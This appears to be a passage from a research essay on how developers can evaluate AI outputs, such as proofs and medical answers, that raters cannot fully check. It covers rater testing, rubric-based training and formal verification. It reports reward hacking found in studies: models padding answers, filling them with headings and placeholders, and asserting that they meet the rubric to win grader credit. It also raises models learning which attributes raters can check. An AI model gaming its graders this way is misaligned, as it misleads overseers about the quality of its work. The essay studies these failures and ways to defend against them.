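A rater needs no expertise to look up the ban, but has to think of doing it. A rubric can help by including a question about whether the business is legal where it would operate. Someone can write that question without knowing the answer, whereas they would need to know it to write a rubric that lists the correct result.

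A single entry on a form can also cover several kinds of check. The undergraduate can easily find out whether a cited paper exists, but to confirm that it contains the lemma the proof needs, they may have to recognise the lemma in different notation or under different assumptions. "Real citations" should therefore be two entries. Validity also includes both easy and hard checks, since the undergraduate can test an inequality by substituting numbers but can't judge a lemma from an unfamiliar field.

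Sorting questions this way only predicts which ones raters will manage to answer. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the repetition in assertive texts, although they only had to read the texts to find it.

### Search, experience and credence qualities

Economists sort the qualities of goods by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge by inspection before buying, from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only after buying. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of canned tuna is an experience quality. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge even after buying.

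Repairs are a standard example. A customer can typically tell afterwards whether a repair solved the problem, but not whether all of the work was necessary (Chiu and Karni, 2020, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*).

For the undergraduate, the clarity of a proof is a search quality and its validity is a credence quality. Validity is even harder to judge than a car repair, since the owner of a badly repaired car at least finds out when it breaks down again. Whether a program works is often an experience quality, because its user will notice if it crashes.

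The same quality can belong to different classes for different buyers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that a patient with medical training may be able to judge whether a proposed treatment is necessary. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. This is only suggestive, because doctors may also differ from other patients in health or attitude to surgery. Chiu and Karni describe a field experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who appeared to know less about the best routes.

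Buyers can also check part of a credence quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin by advising customers to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The old part is evidence that the mechanic replaced something, and a customer who can recognise a worn part can also tell whether the repair was necessary. References in a proof are similar. The undergraduate can confirm that a cited paper exists, while a specialist can also see whether it supports the argument.

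### Testing raters on known errors

A developer can find out what a rater can check by giving them outputs whose faults the developer already knows. For the undergraduate, specialists would confirm that a set of proofs is correct, then plant one error each in half of them. The error might be an invented reference, a changed theorem statement, a reversed inequality or a false lemma. The undergraduate would fill in the form without knowing which proofs contained errors.

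For each attribute, the developer would then calculate how often the undergraduate approved it when it was sound and when it was faulty, which are the rates $t$ and $f$ from the earlier calculations. If the undergraduate approved 5% of the invented references but 85% of the false lemmas, the developer could rely on the undergraduate's citation scores but should ignore their approvals of lemmas.

Estimating a rater's false approval rate requires a fair number of cases. If a rater approves 5 of 50 faulty references, the observed rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 21%.

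*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of long solutions for tests of this kind, in fields including medicine, mathematics and programming. Experts had either confirmed each solution or identified specific errors in it. Recchia and colleagues tested language models on these solutions and scored separately whether a model noticed that a solution was flawed and whether it named the right flaw. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at naming the flaw.

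A rater who rejects a flawed proof for the wrong reason is right only by luck. Some arguments in the material reach the right verdict about computer programs through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40.1% of these arguments, and human experts did so in 26.4%. The experts often disagreed with one another, so some of the faults may have been ambiguous.

Even specialists miss errors in their own fields. On difficult medical questions, a single clinician identified the recorded error in 34.4% of the flawed answers, while the best model identified it in 80.4%. A developer should therefore test the specialists as well as the undergraduate.

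Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that errors people introduce on purpose may differ from those a deceptive model would make. A reversed inequality planted by a specialist may also be easier to spot than a false lemma a model writes to fill a gap. Developers can reduce this problem by including errors that experts found in a model's own work, such as those in the refereed First Proof solutions.

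The form should also let raters answer "cannot assess", much as the mathematicians in *RMA* could answer "inconclusive". Without that option, an undergraduate who doesn't know whether a lemma is true must still enter a score, and the developer can't tell that guess from a score based on knowledge.

Raters need a reason to use the option, though. If "cannot assess" earned no more than an incorrect verdict, readers would always do better by guessing. Suppose instead that a correct verdict earns 2 units and an incorrect one 1, the same ratio as in Wen and colleagues' reading task, and that "cannot assess" earns 1.75. A reader who has a probability $q$ of being right expects

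$$2q + (1-q) = 1 + q$$

units from giving a verdict, so giving one pays only if $q$ is above 75%.

A "cannot assess" option works only if raters know how likely they are to be right. A student who is confident that incorrect physics feedback is good would rate it highly instead of choosing "cannot assess". The developer can check for such overconfidence by using the planted errors to count how often a rater's definite verdicts were right.

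### Agreement without accuracy

Known errors are expensive to prepare, so developers often measure how well raters agree with one another instead. Agreement limits how accurate the raters can be, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. Suppose two raters give yes-or-no verdicts and agree on a share $A$ of the cases. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. When they agree, they could both be right or both be wrong. Their average accuracy therefore satisfies

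$$\frac{1-A}{2} \le \text{average accuracy} \le \frac{1+A}{2}.$$

Two raters who agree 90% of the time could have an average accuracy anywhere from 5% to 95%.

Song and colleagues showed that agreement can easily rise without any new evidence about quality. They had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade answers to 100 writing tasks. When each grader wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between their scores was 0.224 on answers by DeepSeek-R1 and 0.254 on answers by Qwen3-235B. They then gave all three graders the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still had them write their own criteria. The correlations rose to 0.543 and 0.702. Sharing a complete rubric made little further difference.

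Song and colleagues conclude that the graders agreed more because the shared headings led them back to the same surface impressions. A less worrying explanation is that two scores for style are easier to compare than a score for style and a score for originality. The study had no human ratings to show whether the graders also became more accurate, so the higher agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

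In the tutoring example, the graders agreed less when their judgments were better. Song and colleagues had them state relevant knowledge and identify their own likely biases before writing a rubric. Claude then detected the legal problem and the inconsistent figures, and its score fell from 9.3 to 6.5. GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, while Gemini's score stayed at 9.9.

Agreement between graders also depends on the outputs they grade. Under a standard rubric, the average correlation between graders was 0.81 for models that had received only basic training and 0.76 for reasoning models, whose answers were better. A developer who measures agreement on weak outputs may therefore overestimate agreement on strong ones.

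Agreement with experts is better evidence than agreement between graders. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with clinical experts to develop RubricsTree, a set of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for judging AI health advice. Graders using these criteria agreed with a separate panel of six experts much more closely (kappa = 0.787) than graders using general principles did (0.431). Agreement was perfect for questions about health data and lowest for explanations (0.657). When the researchers corrupted the AI system's instructions or the user's data, the graders' scores fell in more than 93% of cases.

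These results support the view that narrow questions are easier to judge reliably than broad ones. But experts wrote the criteria and language models applied them, so the study doesn't show that non-experts could do the same. Some of the agreement may have come from using a shared list, as with the five headings.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) compared models' judgments with experts' on each criterion. They trained a language model to write research plans, and 25 machine learning experts compared its plans from before and after the training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 research goals. Three other models then made the same comparisons. The table shows how often each model agreed with the majority of the experts, followed by kappa.

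| Criterion | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 83.6% / 0.326 | 83.8% / 0.257 | 78.0% / −0.085 |
| Soundness | 80.5% / 0.317 | 77.3% / 0.034 | 69.6% / 0.045 |
| Clear to execute | 65.8% / 0.325 | 50.0% / 0.088 | 64.1% / 0.220 |
| Feasibility | 70.9% / 0.232 | 62.8% / 0.163 | 73.3% / 0.203 |
| Predicted outcomes | 78.6% / 0.407 | 75.6% / 0.012 | 55.4% / −0.045 |

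GPT-5 agreed with the experts most often on whether a plan addressed the requirements, as the sorting by type of check would suggest. But the experts usually preferred the trained model's plan on this criterion, so a grader that always chose that plan would often have agreed with them. By kappa, which corrects for this, agreement was highest on predicted outcomes, which nobody can determine just by reading a plan.

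The order may partly reflect chance, since the margin of error for GPT-5's kappa on overall preference was about 0.2. Still, Gemini's kappas for soundness and predicted outcomes were close to zero despite raw agreement above 75%. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were also only predicting outcomes.

Goel and colleagues also compared how the models applied rubrics to individual plans. The models agreed fairly well on whether a plan covered everything in a rubric item (kappa of 0.57 to 0.63). They agreed much less on whether the plan had overlooked flaws or justified its choices well (kappa of about 0.35 at most). Agreement was therefore highest when they mainly had to look for something specific in the plan.

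A grader's passes and failures can also deserve different amounts of trust. In the trained model's plans, GPT-5 passed only 29.3% of the items that most experts passed, but it failed 95.0% of those that most experts failed. These figures imply that the experts passed about 97% of the items GPT-5 passed but failed only about 20% of the items it failed, so by the experts' standard its passes were much more reliable than its failures. The experts were lenient, and tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it even imperfectly.

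### What a failed check is worth

An undergraduate can check some of the conditions a correct proof must meet. The proof must establish the requested theorem, its arithmetic must be sound, its assumptions on page eight can't contradict those on page two, and the papers it relies on must exist. A proof that fails any of these checks is wrong or at least incomplete, but one that passes them all may still be wrong, so a failed check is more informative than a passed one.

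A correct proof can still contain a faulty reference, which the First Proof grading rules allowed. A proof should therefore fail the citation check only if an essential step depends on a source that doesn't exist.

Suppose again that 80% of the proofs are right. Suppose also that the checks fail 40% of wrong proofs and 2% of right ones, because the undergraduate makes some mistakes and some faults are harmless. Four independent checks that each failed 12% of wrong proofs and 0.5% of right ones would have about these combined rates. Out of 1,000 proofs, the results would be:

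| Result | Right proofs | Wrong proofs | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at least one check | 16 | 80 | 83% are wrong |
| Passes every check | 784 | 120 | 87% are right |

The 87% follows from the earlier formula for approvals, with $p$ = 0.8, $t$ = 0.98 and $f$ = 0.6. The matching formula for failures is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{(1-p)(1-f)}{(1-p)(1-f) + p\,(1-t)} = \frac{0.080}{0.096} \approx 0.83.$$

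A failure raises the probability that a proof is wrong from 20% to 83%, but a pass raises the probability that it is right only from 80% to 87%, because 120 of the 200 wrong proofs also pass. The errors in those 120 may lie in lemmas the undergraduate can't judge, so the developer should record a pass as "no fault found".

Still, 87% is better than the 84% for the undergraduate's own approval in the earlier example, so on these assumptions the developer would learn more from the checks than from the undergraduate's opinion of the whole proof. If the checks and that opinion were independent, a proof that passed the checks and that the undergraduate also approved would be right about 89% of the time. For the checks alone to match the expert's 95%, they would have to fail nearly 80% of the wrong proofs.

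When fewer of the proofs are right, a failed check is almost conclusive evidence that a proof is wrong, but a pass is still weak evidence that it is right. If only 3 in 16 were right, about 99% of the proofs that failed would be wrong, but only about 27% of those that passed would be right.

### Different raters and adapting models

The main objection to relying on this separation between checkable and uncheckable attributes is that it varies by rater and field. An undergraduate who has studied probability might recognise a false lemma about coin flips that a classmate would accept, but be unable to judge a proof in geometry. A developer can deal with this by testing each rater in each field, although that takes time and money.

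Testing raters with planted errors is harder for superhuman outputs, because specialists can plant errors only in work they already understand. An undergraduate might catch 95% of reversed inequalities in ordinary proofs and far fewer in a proof that used unfamiliar notation, and the developer would have no way to measure the difference.

A model may also learn which attributes raters can check, as sellers sometimes learn what their customers can check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe a garage whose customers can tell only whether their cars run. A dishonest owner would make a cheap repair and charge for an expensive one. If customers ask for the replaced parts, the owner can no longer do that, but has more reason to carry out an expensive repair that the car doesn't need.

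Training can have a similar effect even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. Goel and colleagues rewarded their model using rubric scores from a frozen copy of the original model. Those scores kept rising, but after about 120 training steps they began to diverge from the scores of a stronger grader, Claude 4 Sonnet. The plans gained unnecessary detail, and the frozen copy's scores for cost efficiency improved while the stronger grader's got worse.

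Goel and colleagues therefore chose a version from step 100 as their main model. The experts still preferred the trained model's plans only 36.4% of the time on feasibility, compared with 70.0% overall.

Supporters of splitting can reply that the separate scores helped to locate the problem, since a single total would not have shown that cost efficiency was getting worse. But Goel and colleagues could see the decline only because they had a stronger grader for comparison. A developer training a model beyond the best available judges would have only scores like the weaker grader's, which kept rising.

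## What happens when training rewards only the checkable attributes?

A developer who has tested the undergraduate knows which of their scores to trust, and could train the model on those scores alone, leaving validity out of the reward. Rewarding wrong answers that look right may be part of why false approvals rose in Wen and colleagues' experiments, and the model could no longer earn points by making wrong proofs look valid. But a valid proof would also earn no more than an invalid one that was equally clear and well referenced.

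### Paying for one of two tasks

Employers have a similar problem when they can measure only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. A teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills, which the tests measure, and $t_2$ into higher-order thinking, which they don't. The school pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of $\alpha$ for each unit of measured progress. If effort costs the teacher $C(t_1, t_2)$, they add effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it pays:

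$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial t_1} = \alpha, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial t_2} = 0.$$

The zero is there because nobody pays for $t_2$. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers willingly do some of this work anyway, until doing more would be a burden.

Let $C_{12}$ be how much an extra unit of $t_1$ raises the cost of the next unit of $t_2$, and let $C_{22}$ be how much an extra unit of $t_2$ raises it. The second condition can keep holding as $t_1$ changes only if

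$$\frac{dt_2}{dt_1} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

A bigger bonus raises $t_1$, which lowers $t_2$ if $C_{12}$ is positive, for example because both tasks use the same lesson time. Suppose each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on thinking skills, and an hour on thinking skills is worth three times as much to the school. Each hour the bonus adds then gains 1 unit of value from basic skills and loses 1.5 from thinking skills. A flat salary would be better than any bonus, even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly.

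If $C_{12}$ is negative, the two kinds of teaching support each other, and a bonus for one increases both. So the danger depends on whether the measured and unmeasured tasks compete.

The attributes of a proof can compete even though a language model has no lesson time to divide. Petrov and colleagues found that wrong proofs were often simpler because they skipped the hard part, so rewarding simplicity could encourage a model to skip it. But rewarding a model for defining every symbol might make its proofs more reliable, if vague notation had been hiding mistakes.

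### Leaving attributes off the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world but gives an AI system a score based on only $J$ of them. The result needs several assumptions:

- The person prefers more of every attribute, and more of any listed attribute raises the score.
- All the attributes draw on a shared limit, so past some point the system can raise one only by lowering another.
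- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The system eventually pushes the score as high as it can go.

If the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a listed one. This would increase the score, so the state could not have been final.

That minimum might be harmless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions to guarantee that the person ends up worse off than any level $u$ they might name. First, the possible states worth at least $u$ must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

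They illustrate this with a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The total value eventually falls whichever two of the four the system optimises, although in the case they plot in detail it rises first.

The guarantee of unlimited harm doesn't apply to the twelve-page proof, because a proof can't be worse than worthless. The result about minimums is more relevant, but developers stop training long before a model reaches the highest possible score. Training on clarity might leave validity unchanged if the model could improve its exposition without affecting the mathematics.

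Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The system could hold the omitted attributes constant, or the person could keep replacing the score with one based on the attributes that currently matter most. Both remedies require someone to know how the omitted attributes are changing, but the undergraduate can't tell whether validity has fallen.

### A medical model with two graders

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experimental test. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the developer wanted. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric.

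In each field, one training run used a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the answers but never supplied the reward. On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% of each.

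The panel let Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish cases where a grader misapplied a criterion from cases where the rubric left out something that matters.

To measure grader failure, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met at every 25th training step and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

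Roughly a third of the errors involved answers that met only part of a criterion, another third involved answers that implied the required point without stating it, and the rest involved answers that discussed the right topic without making the required claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

Grader failure also showed up on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316.

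### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

Using a better grader did not fix the rubric's flaws. After the medical run with the strong grader, the panel models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 questions. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

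| Attribute | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. Presence criteria, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", carried 90.2% of the weight. Truth criteria carried 3.6%, and constraints, such as not inventing eligibility rules, carried 5.0%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth criteria and constraints they met, taken together, slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%.

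Many of the presence criteria did contain correct answers. Nearly half of the total weight was for specific assertions, for example that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. The model therefore earned credit for true statements but lost little for any false ones it added.

The answers also nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training. They found that answers meeting more presence criteria contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of presence criteria met (−0.01).

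The 0.85-point fall in factual correctness doesn't show that the model's individual claims became less reliable. The judges' instructions tied the scale to the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two false claims and a 3 for three or four, so a longer answer would get a lower rating even if each claim was as reliable as before.

A proof's validity, though, depends on the number of errors. If each step independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a 20-step proof has a 67% chance of being valid, and a 55-step proof has a 33% chance.

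*Baichuan-M2* (2025), a report on a medical model, also found that training on rubrics led to longer answers, which tended to "cover everything". A rubric can even reward a false answer directly. In an example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the evidence did not support a definite answer, but a response that confidently gave a probability of 0.0% earned 64 more points than the honest one.

### How far the result goes

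Mahmoud and colleagues used only language models as judges. On answers that human experts had also marked, the panel models scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with the experts, close to how well human experts agree with one another. But the panel models may miss the same flaws as the graders they were checking.

The evidence for the explanation based on presence criteria is correlational, because nobody retrained the model with a different mix of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so they don't know how much the results vary by chance. Still, judges without the rubric preferred the original model in all four main runs. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same growth in grader failure under the weak medical grader, but Mahmoud and colleagues don't report how judges without the rubric rated those models.

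Overall quality fell less with the strong grader than with the weak one. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong grader. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. These rubrics also included a few truth criteria, so a reward based only on what a non-expert can check might do worse.

### Thresholds instead of rewards

One remedy is to treat checkable attributes as minimum requirements. A proof would have to be clear enough to read, but extra clarity would earn nothing. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, once the teacher reaches the standard, further improvement earns no bonus, so the bonus no longer draws effort away from the other task.

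*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) found detailed rubric scores unstable as a reward, so it uses essential criteria to choose which groups of sampled answers the model learns from, and a separate reward to rank the answers within each group. Baichuan-M2's developers similarly rewarded shorter answers only once their quality was adequate.

A developer can also give the other rewards only when the answer is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that doing so stopped an AI agent from raising its reward while its answers got worse. The guide recommends this over adjusting the weights, but warns that it fails if the model almost never answers correctly, because the model then almost never receives the other rewards.

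That agent's developers could measure correctness. Suppose instead that a developer relies on the undergraduate's pass-or-fail verdict on a proof's validity, and multiplies the proof's other scores by it. A correct proof with other scores of 0.70 passes 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.63. A wrong but more polished proof with other scores of 0.95 passes 70% of the time, so its average reward is about 0.67, and training would favour it. The expert passes only 20% of wrong proofs, so using the expert's verdict would cut the wrong proof's average reward to 0.19.

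Thresholds on the checkable attributes alone avoid this problem, but they give the developer no basis for rewarding one passing proof over another. The developer can use these thresholds to limit the harm from rewarding polish, but not to teach the model to write valid proofs.

### Penalties for false claims

If rubrics reward what an answer includes and ignore its errors, an obvious fix is to penalise them. *ConRub-Med* (2026) marks whether the answer covers each rubric item correctly, leaves it out, or gets it wrong. A yes-or-no item would treat a missing dose the same as a dangerous one.

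The resulting model scored 39.0 on the hardest part of HealthBench after training on 5,166 questions. An earlier system had reached 33.6 with 8,000 samples and 37.3 with 28,000. *ConRub-Med* also changed how models wrote the rubrics and how training handled tied scores, so the three verdicts may account for only some of the improvement.

Simple penalties are easy to get around. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) warns against penalising the share of claims that are false in long answers. An answer with 4 false claims out of 20 has an error rate of 20%, but adding 20 obvious truths halves that rate without correcting anything. The developers therefore gave redundant claims less weight and made the size of the penalty depend on how well the answer did the task.

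Penalties can also push a model towards saying too little. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) points out that methods for checking claims evaluate what a model says, not what a full answer should contain, so it adds a rubric for coverage. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes a separate penalty for answers shorter than 50 characters.

All these methods need a checker that can recognise false claims. In the medical checker study, a checker that called almost every claim neutral left the reward practically unchanged. An inaccurate checker can do more harm by penalising true claims. Suppose 20% of the claims in a set of proofs are false, and the undergraduate flags 30% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, the undergraduate would penalise 60 false ones and 80 true ones.

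Adding a general criterion to the rubric that every claim be correct and supported has the same weakness. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) tests such a criterion as one of the simpler alternatives to its own method. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model learned to assert that its answers were correct or met the rubric. The grader gave credit for this, and scores fell under a second grader instructed not to reward such assertions alone. An undergraduate who reads "it is easy to verify that this bound is sharp" could also accept the claim without checking it.

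### Revising the rubric

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find and fill gaps in a rubric before training begins. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. If a second model confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric until the bad answer loses points, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the original rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks.

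They tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Across nine sets of pairs, rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt chose the better answer 70.1% of the time, and the revised rubrics chose it 77.1% of the time. When the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing a flawed answer, the figure was 71.7%, so concrete bad answers were evidently more useful than general criticism.

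They then trained three small models, and the revised rubrics gave the best results on 13 of 15 measures. But GPT-4.1 judged the answers and the tests covered general quality, so the improvement may not extend to factual correctness.

These revisions stop before training, so they can't address a trick the model finds later. *CARE* (2026) adds new constraints to counter reward hacking and sets the whole reward to zero if an answer breaks one. But Shan and Shao warn that revising the rubric and the model together risks feedback loops, criteria that drift from their purpose, and dependence on the evaluator.

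Someone also has to recognise the flaw. The model in the Paris example could do so because it knew where Paris is. If an attacker wrote a proof with a false lemma that no available judge could detect, the rubric would stay the same. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the judging model's mistakes can carry over into the revised rubric. Similarly, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reorganises criteria into groups and automatically checks that every criterion has a place, but not that the new descriptions are factually correct.

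### Checks kept out of training

Another approach is to withhold some of the criteria at random. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out about 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. If a model learns to open every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organized", the summary earns nothing from that criterion on steps that omit it. Within a step, all answers to the same question are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

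A cheap grader supplied the reward during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger grader that cost about 20 times as much scored the model on separate questions. The table shows the stronger grader's scores for an eight-billion-parameter model trained on science questions for 600 steps.

| Criteria left out at each step | Highest score | Fall from the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 21.5 points |
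| About 30% | 69.4% | 18.0 points |
| About 50% | 69.8% | 16.4 points |

Leaving criteria out slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In medicine, the average score late in training was 30.1% with half of the rubric left out and 28.2% with the full rubric. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's answers led to a lower score than either (27.0%), perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria the model was learning to exploit. In science, when no criteria were left out, the model's answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

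Criteria that Yang, Guo and colleagues left out at one step could return at the next. The stronger grader, by contrast, never supplied any reward, but its scores showed when further training had become harmful. In the medical run, its scores peaked around step 240 while the cheap grader's scores kept rising, much as the weaker grader's scores did in Goel and colleagues' experiment.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that can be measured without a second grader. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. When this gap stops shrinking, the model has stopped learning the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

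However, the signal can miss an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a grader known biases to test warning signs more generally, so that they could identify when a model began to exploit them. Detectors can then be tested against known cases, though real graders may have biases that nobody thought to include.

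A check kept out of training is therefore most useful if it measures something the reward leaves out. For proofs, specialists could judge validity on a random sample before and after training, with their verdicts kept out of the reward. If they judged 100 proofs each time, they would probably detect a fall from 80% valid to 65%. For just a 50% chance of detecting a fall to 75%, they would need to judge more than 500 each time. If the developer kept choosing whichever version did best on the sample, the specialists' mistakes would begin to influence the choice.

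## What can be done about the part raters cannot check?

If a developer knows which attributes the undergraduate can check, the undergraduate can rate those alone, and the developer can find another way to check whether the proofs are valid. Proof-checking software could do this, or an AI assistant could help the undergraduate do it. The developer could also ask several specialists who each know part of the subject, or pay experts to review a sample of the proofs.

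### Proof-checking software

Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

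Software can check proofs that are far too long for people to check. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude and published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. By the next day, the non-profit that develops Lean had run its checker and said it had "full confidence" in the proof. Human referees could not certify a much shorter proof after years of review. That was Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the best way to pack spheres, which took hundreds of pages and long computer calculations (*As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, The Indian Express).

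Formal verification is the best answer to the bottleneck argument, because it lets people know that a proof is valid without having to follow it. But it only works if somebody supplies a formal proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error invalidated the central argument of one, whose construction the other two relied on (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three came from a group without Lean proofs.

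OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof. The revisions and the three withdrawals make up 2.4% of the total, but the share with errors is probably higher, because few people had read the manuscripts by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs without Lean code to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

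Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would have left the experts free to concentrate on the rest. They could have started with the manuscripts that others depend on, since one careful review of the paper with the sign error would have caught the problem in all three.

### What a formal proof leaves open

The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement matches what they meant. This is easy to get wrong. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in code. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is also valid, but it is uninformative because no case can satisfy those assumptions.

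For the twelve-page proof, the undergraduate would only have to judge whether a few lines of code and the definitions behind them match the requested theorem, instead of checking every step. That is a much smaller job, and the form already has an entry for it. But an undergraduate who has never used Lean could miss the problem with subtraction, so a developer should test this skill with planted errors too.

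A valid formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, along with a Lean version. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the problem is solved, but a rater who approved the paper because of the code would be approving an argument that Lean never checked.

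A correct result may still not be worth having. Mathematicians believe the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, but James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of OpenAI's manuscripts related to his field and thought only seven were relevant. Terence Tao argued in an October 2026 lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. Clarity and importance become more useful for comparing proofs once software has settled whether the proofs are valid. The undergraduate can help assess clarity, but an expert is a better judge of what other experts will find clear and of what matters.

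Most of what raters judge has no formal version, so no proof checker can confirm that a legal memo weighs the precedents sensibly or that a treatment suits a patient.

### Showing raters the evidence

An AI assistant is easier to apply to ordinary text. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment with Gemini's answers, an AI fact-checker did better than people working alone. The researchers also tested how to combine the two.

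They ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and took its most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict. When confidence was 62% or lower, they used the majority verdict of several human raters instead. The human verdicts replaced the AI's on 280 of the 1,918 sentences and were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI's. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%.

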